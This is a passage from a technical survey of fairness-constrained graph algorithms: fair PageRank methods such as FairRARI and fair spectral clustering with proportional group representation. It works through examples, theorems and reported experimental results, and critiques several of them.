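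FairGD usually comes close to the target with a smaller change to the matrix, especially when the target is near the original share. The comparison is a little unfair to LFPR, because Wang and colleagues ran it with uniform restarts, and it misses the target slightly without its own restart vector. On MIND, the restricted versions of FairGD missed targets above 0.5. AdaptGD had the lowest group-adapted loss on every dataset except Twitter, where LFPR had a lower loss. However, AdaptGD often needed larger changes than other methods on Blogs and Slashdot.

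The rank correlations are harder to interpret. FairGD clearly preserved the order within groups only on MIND. On Twitter the original share was 0.42, so a target of 0.4 should require little change, but the correlation was near zero. For Blogs, Wang and colleagues report that left-wing blogs originally had 48% of the score, which is also the left-wing share of the nodes. Other researchers found that these blogs had 33% and 25% of the score.

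### Constraining the scores themselves

Kariotakis and Konar start from the fact that PageRank scores minimize a certain function. On an undirected graph, where d(i) is the degree of node i, the function is (up to a constant factor)

f(x) = (1 − γ) Σ₍links₎ (x(i)/d(i) − x(j)/d(j))² + γ Σ₍nodes₎ (x(i) − v(i))²/d(i)

The first sum is small if linked nodes have similar scores per link, and the second is small if the scores stay near the restart vector. Fair PageRank then means minimizing f over only those scores that satisfy a fairness rule. Their method, FairRARI, repeats two steps until the scores stop changing:

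```
y = γv + (1 − γ)xP              (one ordinary PageRank step)
x = the fair scores nearest to y    (projection)
```

If the rule sets each group's total, the projection subtracts the same amount from every score in a group and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount that gives the group its required total. In the eight-node graph at φ = 0.6, the first round gives each red node 0.15 and each blue node 0.10. The next PageRank step changes these to 0.136 and 0.114, and the projection restores them to 0.15 and 0.10, so the loop has converged.

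The loop ends with a projection, so its output always meets the rule. Kariotakis and Konar state in a theorem that the loop converges to one result on any graph, with the remaining error shrinking by at least a factor of 1 − γ in each round. In a second theorem, they state that this result minimizes f if the walk is reversible, which means that in the long run it crosses every link equally often in both directions. Walks on undirected graphs are always reversible.

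Both theorems hold for undirected graphs in which all nodes have the same degree, such as the eight-node graph, but the published proofs do not work for graphs in general. The convergence proof assumes that following the links never moves two sets of scores further apart. That assumption fails in a star, where many outer nodes link only to a centre, because small differences at the outer nodes add up at the centre. The second theorem fails even for three nodes in a row. If the middle node and one end are red and φ = 0.5, the loop gives the middle node a score of 0.412, but f is smallest when that score is 0.383.

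Directed graphs pose a further problem because walks on them are rarely reversible. Kariotakis and Konar argue that restarts make the walk nearly reversible on their two directed datasets. But for Blogs, the average mismatch they report between the two directions (9 × 10⁻⁷) is larger than the average flow between two blogs (about 7 × 10⁻⁷).

The fairness rule can be any closed convex set of scores, and Kariotakis and Konar propose three:

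- **Group sum:** each group k receives exactly φₖ of the score. With two groups this is φ-fairness, and it extends to any number of groups.
- **Minimum score:** each node in a chosen part of group k receives at least αₖ. The group totals are free.
- **Both:** the group totals are fixed and the chosen nodes also have a minimum.

The minimum score is meant to protect the nodes that would otherwise score lowest, in the spirit of John Rawls's theory of justice. But the experiments that combine both rules applied the minimum to the best-connected 1% of a group.

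### Correcting the scores afterwards

A simpler option is to run ordinary PageRank and correct the scores once. This post-processing adds the same amount to every red score and subtracts the same amount from every blue score, stopping at zero. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues used it to compute a lower bound on the utility loss, and Kariotakis and Konar also use it as a lower bound.

Their example is the network of 92 political books, where 43 left-wing books (red) have 47% of the total PageRank score and 49 right-wing books (blue) have the rest. To reach a target of φ = 0.9 for red, post-processing adds 0.01 to each red score and must take 0.43 from the blue books, which have only 0.53. Because the deduction is uniform, the lowest blue scores reach zero first. 37 of the 49 blue books end with a score of zero, and the other 12 share the remaining 10%. FairRARI reaches the same target and leaves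 no book at zero.

The difference arises because FairRARI's corrections spread along the links. If no node ends at zero, FairRARI's scores under the group-sum rule are those of ordinary PageRank with more restarts in one group and fewer in the other, spread evenly within each group. (This follows from setting x equal to y minus a constant for each group and solving for x.) A group's implied share of restarts can be negative, so FairRARI can reach targets that FSPR cannot. For φ = 0.7 in the eight-node graph, 127% of the restarts would have to land on red nodes and −27% on blue ones. The group-sum rule still allows scores of zero, which only a minimum score rules out.

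Kariotakis and Konar tested FairRARI on 22 datasets. They measured distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in score. FairRARI's distance stayed very close to the lower bound, and it preserved the original ranking better than FSPR and LFPR did for most targets and on most datasets. When the target equalled the original share, FairRARI changed nothing, while the older methods typically had a distance of around 0.5.

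That last figure is plausible for LFPR, which changes steps even when the totals are already right. It can't be correct for an exact solution of FSPR, which could keep the uniform restart vector. Whenever the restarts implied by FairRARI are not negative, FSPR could use the same ones, so an exact FSPR solution would be at least as close to the original scores in squared distance as FairRARI's. The large losses reported for FSPR at such targets must come from the solver or its settings, and are not evidence that FairRARI finds better scores there.

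FairRARI has a clearer advantage in running time. It took at most 10% longer than ordinary PageRank, while older methods could take over 5,000% longer. Kariotakis and Konar compared each method with a PageRank program written in the same language, but note that the implementations may explain part of the difference.

### Which parts of a network can anyone change?

Kariotakis and Konar left FairGD and AdaptGD out of their main comparison because both missed the target share by a wide margin. They are right that reweighting does not guarantee that the target will be met, and that some targets lie outside its range. But on every two-group dataset except Blogs, FairGD, AdaptGD, Fairwalk and CrossWalk all missed the target by the same amount in the supporting test. Wang and colleagues found clear differences between these methods, including on Twitter. Identical results from four different algorithms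 suggest a problem with how the code ran, so the true size of the miss is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues argue that only the link weights should be changed. If the restart probability γ and the restart vector could also be changed, they point out, setting γ = 1 and restarting in each group with the desired probability would make the scores perfectly fair, but the scores would ignore the links. A social network can, however, adjust link weights by showing a user more posts from one contact and fewer from another.

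*Link Recommendations for PageRank Fairness* (Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues, 2022) proposes recommending new contacts to users, to make the network itself fairer. Wang and colleagues consider this less practical because users may ignore the recommendations.

The better method depends on what the scores are for. A search engine that sorts results by PageRank can change the scores freely, so it can apply FairRARI and meet the target exactly. If PageRank instead models how people move through a network, changing the scores does not change where they go. After FairRARI assigns red 0.6 in the eight-node graph, a person who follows the original links still spends half the time at blue nodes. Changing that requires different links or link weights.

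### A fair share of score does not fix places in the list

None of FairRARI's three rules refers to the order of the nodes. Suppose four red nodes score 0.125 each and four blue nodes score 0.17, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.08. Each colour has half the total, so the scores satisfy the group-sum rule at φ = 1/2. They also meet an added requirement that every red node score at least 0.125. Yet blue nodes take the top two places, followed by the four red nodes and the other two blue nodes.

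Espín-Noboa and colleagues directly measured the minority's representation in the ranking. For each cut-off, such as the top 5% or 10%, they subtracted the minority's share of all nodes from its share of the nodes above the cut-off. They averaged the differences and counted a result within 0.05 of zero as fair. In simulated networks where new links favoured popular nodes regardless of group, PageRank scores were moderately unequal and both groups were fairly represented. Adding homophily made the scores more unequal and led to under-representation. The majority's homophily was the best predictor of the outcome, with about twice the weight of the minority's homophily, and the minority's size mattered much less. When the majority preferred to link to the minority, the minority was over-represented.

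A homophilic majority lowers the ranking of any less homophilic minority, so Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that a minority's members could gain visibility by linking more to each other. This would improve their overall ranking but make personalized scores more segregated, much as reweighting did in the eight-node graph at φ = 0.6.

They also fitted their models to four real networks. Popularity alone best explained the rankings in a physics citation network and a retweet network. For links between political blogs and between Wikipedia pages on US politicians, the best model included homophily by political leaning and by gender.

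The effect of homophily also depends on the ranking algorithm. HITS gives a page a high score if good hubs link to it, and a page is a good hub if it links to high-scoring pages. Stoica and colleagues found that HITS amplifies existing bias against a minority, whereas PageRank mostly reproduces it. They identified homophily as the root cause of the amplification.

When Kariotakis and Konar compared the methods at different depths of the ranking, FairRARI generally stayed near φ, while FSPR and LFPR often strayed far from it. Nothing in FairRARI enforces this, so it is only an observation about their datasets. It also concerns score rather than the number of people listed.

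Controlling nodes' places in the ranking requires a rule for the ranking itself. In the example above, taking the highest-scoring remaining node of each colour in turn puts one blue and one red node in the top two. This leaves every score unchanged, but it ranks a red node with 0.125 above a blue node with 0.17.

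## Spectral clustering with proportional groups in every cluster

Whether a clustering is fair depends on which people it groups together. If a health programme works through one leader from each of five communities, and all members of a minority are in the same community, at most one leader can come from that minority, however large it is. The usual fairness requirement is that every community has roughly the same mix of groups as the whole graph.

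### Balance and proportional representation

Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, a paper they first presented in 2017, measure the mix of two groups in a cluster by its balance:

balance = min(red nodes / blue nodes, blue nodes / red nodes)

A cluster with equal numbers of each colour has balance 1, and a cluster with only one colour has balance 0. The balance of a whole clustering is that of its least balanced cluster.

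The idea comes from disparate impact, a doctrine in US discrimination law. Chierichetti and colleagues summarize it as requiring that decisions not use a protected attribute explicitly and that their results not differ disproportionately between protected classes. Fair clustering gives up the first aim to achieve the second, because ignoring the attribute does not ensure fairness.

No clustering can be more balanced than the graph itself. In the DBLP network, where 17% of the authors are women, the highest possible balance is 0.17/0.83, or about 0.2. Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues (2019), in *Guarantees for Spectral Clustering with Fairness Constraints*, therefore aim for proportional representation, which means that each group has the same share of every cluster as of the whole graph:

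|V ∩ C| / |C| = |V| / n for every group V and every cluster C

They also extend balance to more than two groups by defining it as the smallest ratio between the sizes of any two groups in the cluster. With two groups, a clustering reaches the highest possible balance exactly when it is proportional, but with three or more, it can reach that balance while the groups of intermediate size are still unevenly spread.

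Papers usually report the average balance over all clusters, which is a more lenient measure than the balance of the least balanced cluster. The average can be high even when one cluster has only one colour, and it can exceed the balance of the whole graph. For example, a graph with 4 red and 8 blue nodes has a balance of 0.5, but splitting it into a cluster with one node of each colour and a cluster with 3 red and 7 blue nodes gives an average balance of 0.71.

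Chierichetti and colleagues designed an algorithm for points with known distances between them. If the groups have equal size, it first pairs each red point with a blue one, keeping the longest distance within a pair as short as possible. It then clusters these pairs, called fairlets, with a standard method. No pair is split, so every cluster has balance 1. In the eight-node graph, with distance measured in steps along the edges, the fairlets are r1 with b1, r2 with b2 and so on, because the nodes in each of these pairs are one step apart and all other red-blue pairs are two steps apart.

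This algorithm always produces perfectly balanced clusters, even if this lowers their quality and leaves some points far from the centre of their cluster. The largest distance from any point to its centre, a standard objective, is at most three times the smallest value possible with perfectly balanced clusters.

### Ordinary spectral clustering

Graph data usually consist of links and not distances, and the standard method for clustering them is spectral clustering. Simply minimizing the number of edges between clusters often separates one node from all the others, so the unnormalized version of the method minimizes RatioCut, which divides the number of edges leaving each cluster by the cluster's size:

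RatioCut = Σ₍clusters₎ Cut(C) / |C|

In the eight-node graph, separating red from blue cuts four edges, so RatioCut is 4/4 + 4/4 = 2. Separating r1 from the other seven nodes also cuts four edges, but its RatioCut is 4/1 + 4/7, or about 4.6.

There are far too many possible clusterings to check them all, so spectral clustering turns the task into a matrix problem. It uses the Laplacian matrix L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D has the degrees of the nodes on its diagonal. If x assigns a number to each node, then

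xᵀLx = Σ₍edges₎ (x(i) − x(j))²

A matrix H with one row per node and one column per cluster can represent any clustering. In the column for cluster C, the members of C have the value 1/√|C| and all other nodes have 0. Only edges that leave C then contribute to the sum above, and each contributes 1/|C|. The column's total is Cut(C)/|C|, and adding up the columns gives

RatioCut = Tr(HᵀLH)

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

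The next step relaxes the problem by allowing any real numbers in H, as long as its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other (HᵀH = I). The best columns are then the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of clusters. Multiplying an eigenvector by L only scales it by a constant, the eigenvalue.

Each node now has a row of k numbers, and the algorithm usually clusters these rows with k-means. K-means assigns each row to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats. In general, nothing guarantees that the resulting RatioCut is close to the best possible.

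The eight-node graph has eight eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue | Number of eigenvectors | Values at the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | the same at every node |
| 2 | 1 | 1 at red nodes, −1 at blue nodes |
| 4 | 3 | the same at each red node and its blue partner, adding up to zero over the four pairs |
| 6 | 3 | opposite at each red node and its blue partner, adding up to zero over the four red nodes |

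For two clusters, the algorithm uses the eigenvectors with eigenvalues 0 and 2. In the matrix of these eigenvectors, all red nodes have identical rows and all blue nodes have a different identical row, so k-means separates red from blue. The minimum of the relaxed problem is 0 + 2 = 2, which equals the RatioCut of this split, so no other division into two clusters has a lower RatioCut. The balance is 0, even though the algorithm never used the colours.

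### Proportional representation as a linear constraint

Kleindessner and colleagues add fairness to this method through a short lemma. For a group V, let f(i) be 1 if node i belongs to V and 0 if it doesn't. If H represents a clustering, the column for cluster C satisfies

Σᵢ (f(i) − |V|/n) H(i, C) = (|V ∩ C| − |V| |C| / n) / √|C|

The right-hand side is zero exactly when V makes up the same share of C as it does of the whole graph. Proportional representation is therefore a set of linear equations in the entries of H. With h groups, equations for h − 1 of them are enough, because the groups' shares of a cluster add up to 1, which determines the last share.

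Let F be the matrix whose columns contain the values f(i) − |V|/n for all groups but one. The fair version of the relaxed problem is

```
minimize     Tr(HᵀLH)
subject to   HᵀH = I
             FᵀH = 0
```

The new constraint limits each column of H to the null space of Fᵀ, the set of all x with Fᵀx = 0. If the columns of a matrix Z are perpendicular, have length 1 and span this null space, every allowed H can be written as ZY for some smaller matrix Y. Substituting ZY for H removes the fairness constraint and leaves an ordinary eigenvector problem for ZᵀLZ. The whole algorithm is:

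```
L = D − A
F = columns f(i) − |V|/n for all groups but one
Z = perpendicular unit vectors spanning the null space of Fᵀ
Y = the k eigenvectors of ZᵀLZ with the smallest eigenvalues
H = ZY
clusters = k-means on the rows of H
```

In the eight-node graph, F has a single column, with 1/2 at red nodes and −1/2 at blue ones. That column is a multiple of the eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, so the constraint removes that eigenvector and leaves the other seven unchanged. The two smallest remaining eigenvalues are 0 and 4.

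Three eigenvectors share the eigenvalue 4, and a program may return any combination of them. Every combination gives each red node the same value as its blue partner, so k-means always keeps partners together. It may put the first two pairs in one cluster and the last two in the other, with a RatioCut of 8/4 + 8/4 = 4, or separate one pair from the other three, with a RatioCut of 6/2 + 6/6 = 4. Both divisions have a balance of 1. The fair relaxed problem has the minimum value 0 + 4, so 4 is the lowest RatioCut of any proportional division of this graph into two clusters, twice the minimum without the fairness constraint.

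Kleindessner and colleagues reject clustering each colour separately and then merging the results, although this would also give balanced clusters. The eight-node graph shows one problem with this approach. All nodes of the same colour are linked, so every division of a colour into two pairs is equally good. The algorithm might divide red into r1, r2 and r3, r4 but blue into b1, b3 and b2, b4. Every way of merging these pairs cuts two of the four links between partners and raises RatioCut to 5.

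A second version of the fair algorithm uses normalized spectral clustering, which minimizes NCut. NCut divides each cut by the sum of the degrees in the cluster instead of the number of nodes. The same linear constraint expresses proportional representation in both versions. In the eight-node graph all degrees are equal, so both versions produce the same clusters.

Neither version guarantees balanced clusters in general, because the constraint applies to the real-valued matrix H, before k-means forms the clusters. FᵀH = 0 means that every group has the same average row, a property known as mean parity, but the rows may still be spread differently around that average. If red rows all lie close to it and blue rows lie far away on either side, k-means can produce clusters with very different mixes of colours.

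### When the algorithm finds the fair clusters

Kleindessner and colleagues prove that their method works on a certain type of random graph. They adapt the stochastic block model, in which the chance of an edge depends only on the clusters of its two nodes. In their variant it also depends on the groups:

| Probability of an edge | Same cluster | Different clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | a | b |
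| Different groups | c | d |

They assume that a > b > c > d. Because b is larger than c, two nodes are more likely to be linked if they share only a group than if they share only a cluster. The graph then has two plausible divisions, one by group and one into clusters that each contain all groups in proportion. In the eight-node graph, if the first two pairs form one cluster and the last two form the other, the shares of node pairs that are linked are 1, 1, 1/2 and 0 for a, b, c and d. These shares fit the assumed order except that a equals b.

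Ordinary spectral clustering picks the wrong division, the one by group, because it has the smaller eigenvalue. With two groups and two clusters, all of equal size, the Laplacian of the average graph has the eigenvalue n(c + d)/2 for the division by group and n(b + d)/2 for the fair one, and c is smaller than b. (For the eight-node graph, these formulas give 2 and 4.) The fairness constraint rules out the division by group, so the algorithm picks the fair one.

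Any one random graph differs from the average graph, and this noise can mix up eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close. With the fairness constraint applied, the eigenvalue for the fair division is separated from the next one by more than n(c − d)/4. The method therefore depends on c − d, which measures how much more often people from different groups are linked when they share a cluster than when they don't.

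The theorem makes three assumptions beyond the order of the probabilities:

- All h groups have n/h nodes, all k clusters have n/k nodes, and each group makes up 1/h of every cluster.
- The probability a is at least C ln n / n for some constant C > 0, so the graph is not too sparse.
- The k-means step finds a solution that costs at most 1 + M times the optimum.

For any r > 0, there are then constants K₁ and K₂, which depend only on C and r, with the following property. If

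a k³ ln n / ((c − d)² n) < K₁ / (1 + M)

then, with probability at least 1 − n⁻ʳ, the unnormalized algorithm misclassifies at most

K₂ (1 + M) a k² ln n / (c − d)²

nodes. In other words, if the graph is large and dense enough for its number of clusters, and the clusters are distinct enough across groups, the algorithm puts almost every node in the right cluster.

The probability is over the random choice of the graph. The numbering of the clusters doesn't matter, and some nodes may be misclassified. If the edge probabilities and the number of clusters stay fixed as the graph grows, the bound on the number of errors grows like ln n, so the bound on the share of misclassified nodes falls toward zero like ln n / n. Statisticians call this weak consistency, or almost exact recovery.

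The theorem implies a lower bound on balance, though it does not state one. Each group has n/(kh) members in each correct cluster. If the algorithm misclassifies m < n/(kh) nodes in total, every cluster has a balance of at least (n/(kh) − m) / (n/(kh) + m). With 4,000 nodes, two groups, two clusters and 20 errors, this is 980/1020, or about 0.96.

The theorem gives no usable number for a real network, because K₁ and K₂ have no stated values and the edge probabilities are unknown. It also assumes that good proportional clusters exist, so it gives no guarantee for networks without them. The edge probabilities may fall as the graph grows, but the share of errors vanishes only if the average number of neighbours grows faster than ln n. The number of clusters may also grow, but more slowly than the cube root of n.

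A similar result holds for the normalized algorithm, but it replaces k³ with k⁴ in the condition above and adds another condition. Kleindessner and colleagues suspect this is stricter than necessary, since the normalized version did better in their experiments.

### Results on synthetic graphs, schools and drug users

On synthetic graphs that met the theorem's assumptions, ordinary spectral clustering always failed to find the fair clusters. Both fair versions found them without error once the graph was large enough, and the normalized version needed far fewer nodes.

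Kleindessner and colleagues then tested cases the theorem doesn't cover. When the sizes of the groups or clusters differed slightly, both versions still worked, though the unnormalized one needed larger graphs. Only the normalized version worked in one of the more extreme cases, where one cluster held 60% of the nodes and four others held 10% each, while the three groups made up 50%, 30% and 20% of every cluster.

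The recorded group memberships can also be wrong. In a test with two groups and four clusters, each member of the first group was relabeled as a member of the second with probability p, while the links stayed the same. Both versions tolerated these errors up to p = 0.15. From p = 0.7, they did no better than ordinary spectral clustering.

They also used three real networks. Two describe friendships at a French high school, with girls and boys as the groups. FriendshipNet links two of its 127 students if one named the other as a friend, and FacebookNet links 155 students by their Facebook friendships. The third, DrugNet, records who knows whom among drug users in Hartford, Connecticut.

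| Network | Groups | Gain in average balance | Cut value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FriendshipNet and FacebookNet | girls, boys | 10% to 34% | almost unchanged |
| DrugNet, 185 people | women, men | 5% and 18% | no marked increase |
| DrugNet, 193 people | African Americans, Latinos, others | 86% and 167% | moderate increase |

The gains for the unnormalized and normalized versions are averages over different numbers of clusters. They are relative to ordinary spectral clustering, so a large percentage gain can reflect a low starting point.

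*Scalable Spectral Clustering with Group Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the shares of girls and boys when the normalized version divides FacebookNet into two clusters. The numbers of students and the balances below follow from these shares.

| Method | Girls in first cluster | Girls in second cluster | Average balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 of 72 (65%) | 23 of 83 (28%) | 0.46 |
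| Fair | 29 of 82 (35%) | 41 of 73 (56%) | 0.66 |
| Exactly proportional | 45% | 45% | 0.82 |

The fair version roughly halves the deviation from proportional representation. Clusters of these sizes should have 37 and 33 girls, so each is still off by eight.

Kleindessner and colleagues were surprised that fairness raised the cut value so little, since Chierichetti and colleagues had found that it worsened the clustering objective considerably in their own setting. This may be partly because the fairlet method enforces a fixed level of balance, whereas the spectral method can stop short of it. The small increase in the school networks is therefore for clusters that are fairer but not exactly proportional, and exact proportionality might raise the cut value more.

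### Making the computation faster

Ordinary spectral clustering is fast on most real networks because the Laplacian is sparse (nearly all its entries are zero). The fair algorithm loses this advantage because ZᵀLZ is generally dense, with almost as many rows as the graph has nodes. For a graph with n nodes, the algorithm's running time grows as n³ and its memory use as n². The normalized version also needs the square root of a large dense matrix.

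Wang and colleagues' algorithm, s-FairSC, avoids both dense matrices. Programs that compute a few eigenvectors only need to multiply the matrix by given vectors, not store it. s-FairSC therefore applies a projection P instead of building Z. P removes the part of a vector that violates the constraint. In the unnormalized problem with two groups, P shifts the values of red and blue nodes so that both colours have the same average. For each multiplication, s-FairSC projects the vector, multiplies it by the sparse Laplacian and projects the result.

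The directions that the projection removes become eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0. In the eight-node graph, the eigenvalue for the red-blue split would fall from 2 to 0, making it one of the two smallest, and the algorithm could return the split it was meant to exclude. Wang and colleagues solve this problem with Hotelling's deflation, which adds a large number σ to the eigenvalues of the removed directions only. With σ = 8, the red-blue split would have the largest eigenvalue.

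For each restart of the eigenvector solver, s-FairSC takes time proportional to the number of edges plus n(h² + k²). With few groups, its total running time is close to that of ordinary spectral clustering. On synthetic graphs with 4,000 nodes, s-FairSC was 12 times faster than the original fair algorithm and equally accurate.

Tonin, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Spectral Clustering under Fairness Constraints*, replace the eigenvector program altogether. They start from the normalized matrix M = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), whose largest eigenvalues correspond to the smallest ones of the normalized Laplacian. They express the problem as a difference of two convex functions, a form for which fast methods exist, and split it into two easier parts. One matrix, H, must have perpendicular columns of length 1, and a second, Y, must satisfy the fairness constraint. The algorithm repeats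 three steps:

1. Update H while Y stays fixed.
2. Update Y while H stays fixed.
3. Adjust the penalty for any difference between MH and Y.

The method uses M² in place of M to make the first step fast. Squaring can change the order of the eigenvalues if some are negative. In the eight-node graph, M has the eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 0 and −1/2. After squaring, the eigenvectors that separate partners (eigenvalue −1/2) would rank above those that keep them together (eigenvalue 0). For graphs, Tonin and colleagues first add slightly more than 1 to every eigenvalue, which makes them all positive, so squaring preserves their order.

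They compared the three algorithms on synthetic graphs with 50 clusters and five groups:

| Nodes | Original algorithm | s-FairSC | Tonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 96 s | 76 s | 3 s |
| 7,500 | 236 s | 89 s | 5 s |
| 10,000 | 496 s | 108 s | 9 s |

All three reached an average balance of 1.0 on these graphs, which contain perfectly fair clusters by design, but on some real datasets the balance after k-means was close to zero. The new method was also faster on real data. On a census dataset of 32,561 people with 25 clusters, it took 16 seconds and s-FairSC took 137, while the original algorithm did not finish within 500 seconds. The new method has a weaker mathematical guarantee, because there is no proof that it always converges, only a proof that if its penalty terms settle down, any limit it reaches satisfies the basic conditions for an optimum.

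Fair-SMW, by Ojeda-Ruiz, Lee and colleagues (2025), keeps the eigenvector program but changes the matrix to reduce the number of restarts. On a network of 28,281 users of the music service Deezer, its fastest variant needed 14 restarts and s-FairSC needed 605. However, that variant doesn't correct for differences in degree. The derivation also treats the non-square matrix Z as if it had an inverse, so in general Fair-SMW solves a related problem rather than the one above.

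*FairAD* (Vuong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first computes new link weights that account for the fairness constraint. It then shrinks the graph to a few representative nodes, clusters these, and uses them to assign all the others. On synthetic graphs with 30,000 nodes, FairAD took two to three minutes, s-FairSC took 13 to 19, and the original algorithm took more than 70. Some of this lead may come from hardware, since FairAD ran on a graphics processor. On five of six real networks, this made it at least ten times faster than the version without one.

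## Checking whether the clusters are balanced

Fair spectral clustering applies its constraint before k-means forms the clusters, so the clusters can be badly unbalanced even when the constraint holds exactly. Checking whether the result is fair requires counting the members of each group in each cluster.

### Why equal averages are not enough

If the matrix H represented actual clusters, giving every group the same average in each column would make every cluster proportional. But in the relaxed problem, two groups with the same average can be spread differently around it.

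A variant of the eight-node graph shows how this affects the clusters. The red nodes keep all six links among themselves, but the blue nodes have only two, b1–b2 and b3–b4. Node r1 is linked to b1 and b3, and r2 to b2 and b4. Half the nodes are still red, so a proportional cluster has balance 1.

For two clusters, the unnormalized fair algorithm computes one constant column, which has no effect on k-means, and one with these values:

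| Nodes | Value |
|---|---|
| b1, b2 | 1/2 |
| r1, r2, r3, r4 | 0 |
| b3, b4 | −1/2 |

Both colours average zero, so the constraint holds exactly. K-means minimises the total squared distance from the nodes to their cluster centres. Separating b1 and b2 from the other six nodes gives a total of 0.33, while putting two red nodes with each blue pair gives 0.50. K-means therefore produces an all-blue cluster with balance 0 and a cluster of four red and two blue nodes with balance 0.5. Ordinary spectral clustering gives the same result, because the eigenvector it uses already meets the constraint.

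### Balance on real data

Tonin and colleagues report the constraint violation and the balance for their fast version of the algorithm on four datasets, each divided into 25 clusters. The violation is the sum of the squared entries of FᵀH, which is zero when the constraint holds exactly. One dataset, LastFM, is a network of music listeners. For the other three, they started with sets of records and made graphs by linking similar records.

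| Dataset | Constraint violation | Average balance | Lowest balance | Ceiling | Average balance with FFSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (5,576 users, 6 nationalities) | 0.000014 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Thyroid (7,200 patients, 3 diagnoses) | 0.000001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | not known | 0.017 |
| Census (32,561 people, 7 groups) | 0.000012 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | not known | 0.005 |
| 4area (35,385 researchers, 4 fields) | 0.000001 | 0.38 | 0.15 | about 0.50 or less | 0.64 |

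The ceiling is the balance of the whole dataset, which is the size of the smallest group divided by the size of the largest. For LastFM, Wang and colleagues give group sizes from 505 to 1,529, so the ceiling is 0.33. A cluster of average size with the same group proportions as the dataset would have about 20 people from the smallest group and 61 from the largest. The average balance is less than 3% of the ceiling, so the unequal group sizes do not explain the result.

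The ceiling for 4area is based on an earlier version of the data with 25,853 researchers. *Clustering without Over-Representation* (2019) reports that 40.2% of them are in the largest field. The other three fields share 59.8%, so the smallest has at most 19.9%, and the ceiling is at most 0.50. The average balance of 0.38 is much closer to the ceiling here, although the least balanced cluster reaches only 0.15.

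Tonin and colleagues do not give the group sizes for Thyroid and Census, and one rare group could make the ceiling very low. If Census had a group of 30 people and another of 15,000, the ceiling would be 0.002. But the average balances are so low that some clusters must lack a group. If all 25 clusters included every group, the average would be at least 25/7,200, or 0.0035, on Thyroid and 25/32,561, or 0.0008, on Census. The lowest balances in the table are above zero, so they are presumably averages over several runs.

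s-FairSC, which solves the eigenvector problem exactly, had almost the same balance as the fast algorithm on all four datasets, so the fast algorithm's approximations don't explain the low balance. Meeting the constraint more precisely doesn't help either. UFSC, which first learns a fairer graph, reduced the violation to about 10⁻²⁴ on LastFM and Thyroid, but its average balance was only 0.016 and 0.003, respectively.

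FFSC, by Feng, Zhong and Pan, replaces the hard constraint with a fairness penalty in the objective. Its average balance was higher on all four datasets, even though it violated the constraint by 4 to 58. On 4area, its average is probably above the ceiling, which would mean that some clusters have a more even mix than the whole dataset and others a less even one, and that is not an improvement by the standard of proportional representation.

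FFSC's reported clustering cost was also worse by a factor of roughly 1,000 or more on every dataset, but the size of this gap is doubtful. Tonin and colleagues say they computed the cost from the normalized matrix and 0-1 cluster memberships, which means it can't exceed twice the number of nodes. FFSC's reported costs on Census and 4area exceed that limit, so the methods' costs are probably on different scales.

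### Enforcing balance in the final step

The most direct remedy is to replace k-means. *Spectral Normalized-Cut Graph Partitioning with Fairness Constraints* (2023) keeps the fair eigenvectors but clusters them with a procedure that works like k-means, except that it keeps each group's share of each cluster between a lower and an upper limit in every round. The final clusters are therefore guaranteed to meet these limits.

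Fairlets, the small balanced sets of Chierichetti and colleagues, could also serve as the final step. In the variant graph, every red node has the value 0 and every blue node is 1/2 away from 0, so any pairing of red with blue is equally good. Clustering the pairs puts two red nodes with b1 and b2 and the other two with b3 and b4. Both clusters then have balance 1, but RatioCut rises from 1.33 to 3, the lowest value possible for a proportional division of this graph into two clusters.

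A node in a fair clustering may not belong to the cluster with the nearest centre, because that cluster may already have enough nodes of its colour. Finding the best fairlets can also be computationally hard, so Chierichetti and colleagues use approximation algorithms, whose guarantees concern distances between points. Fairlets still guarantee balance when applied to eigenvectors, but they don't bound the number of links cut.

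*Towards Fair Representation* (2025) gives algorithms that turn any existing clustering of red and blue points into a fair one. When neither colour's total is a multiple of the other's, the result is at most 33 times as far from the original as the nearest fair clustering is. This guarantee also does not cover the cut value.

A weaker requirement is a cap on each group's share of a cluster, which prevents any group from dominating but can leave a small group out entirely. The algorithm in *Clustering without Over-Representation* exceeds the cap by at most two people in any cluster. On 4area, with 25 clusters and a cap of 45%, the worst excess was one researcher, compared with 32 for a standard method that ignored the groups. However, the largest distance from a researcher to a cluster centre was 62% greater than with the standard method.

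### Adding fairness to modularity

Spectral clustering requires the number of clusters in advance. Many community detection programs choose it themselves by maximizing modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share expected if links were random but every node kept its degree. Panayiotou, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *MOUFLON*, add a fairness score F to the modularity Q and maximize

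αQ + (1 − α)F

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of modularity. Their program first groups nodes by modularity alone and then merges or rearranges whole communities to improve the combined score. It can handle a network of 1.6 million users, but it doesn't guarantee any level of balance.

F compares each community's balance with the balance expected from the mix of groups in the network. A community that reaches the expected balance scores 1, and any other scores 1 minus the shortfall. F is the average of these scores, weighted by community size. Without the weights, a program could get a high score by creating many tiny communities with one member of each group.

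The score can be misleading when one group is small. In a network with 10% red nodes, a large community with the same proportion of red nodes has a balance of about 0.11. An all-blue community has a balance of zero, which is only 0.11 lower, so it scores 0.89, and a completely segregated clustering has an F of about 0.89. Dividing a community's balance by the expected balance would give zero instead.

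In the original eight-node graph, separating red from blue gives Q = 0.25 and F = 0. Putting all eight nodes in a single community gives Q = 0 and F = 1, which has a higher combined score when α is below 0.8. If the first step finds the red and blue communities, the second can only merge them into one, because it never splits a community. Panayiotou and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can prevent moves that would improve fairness.

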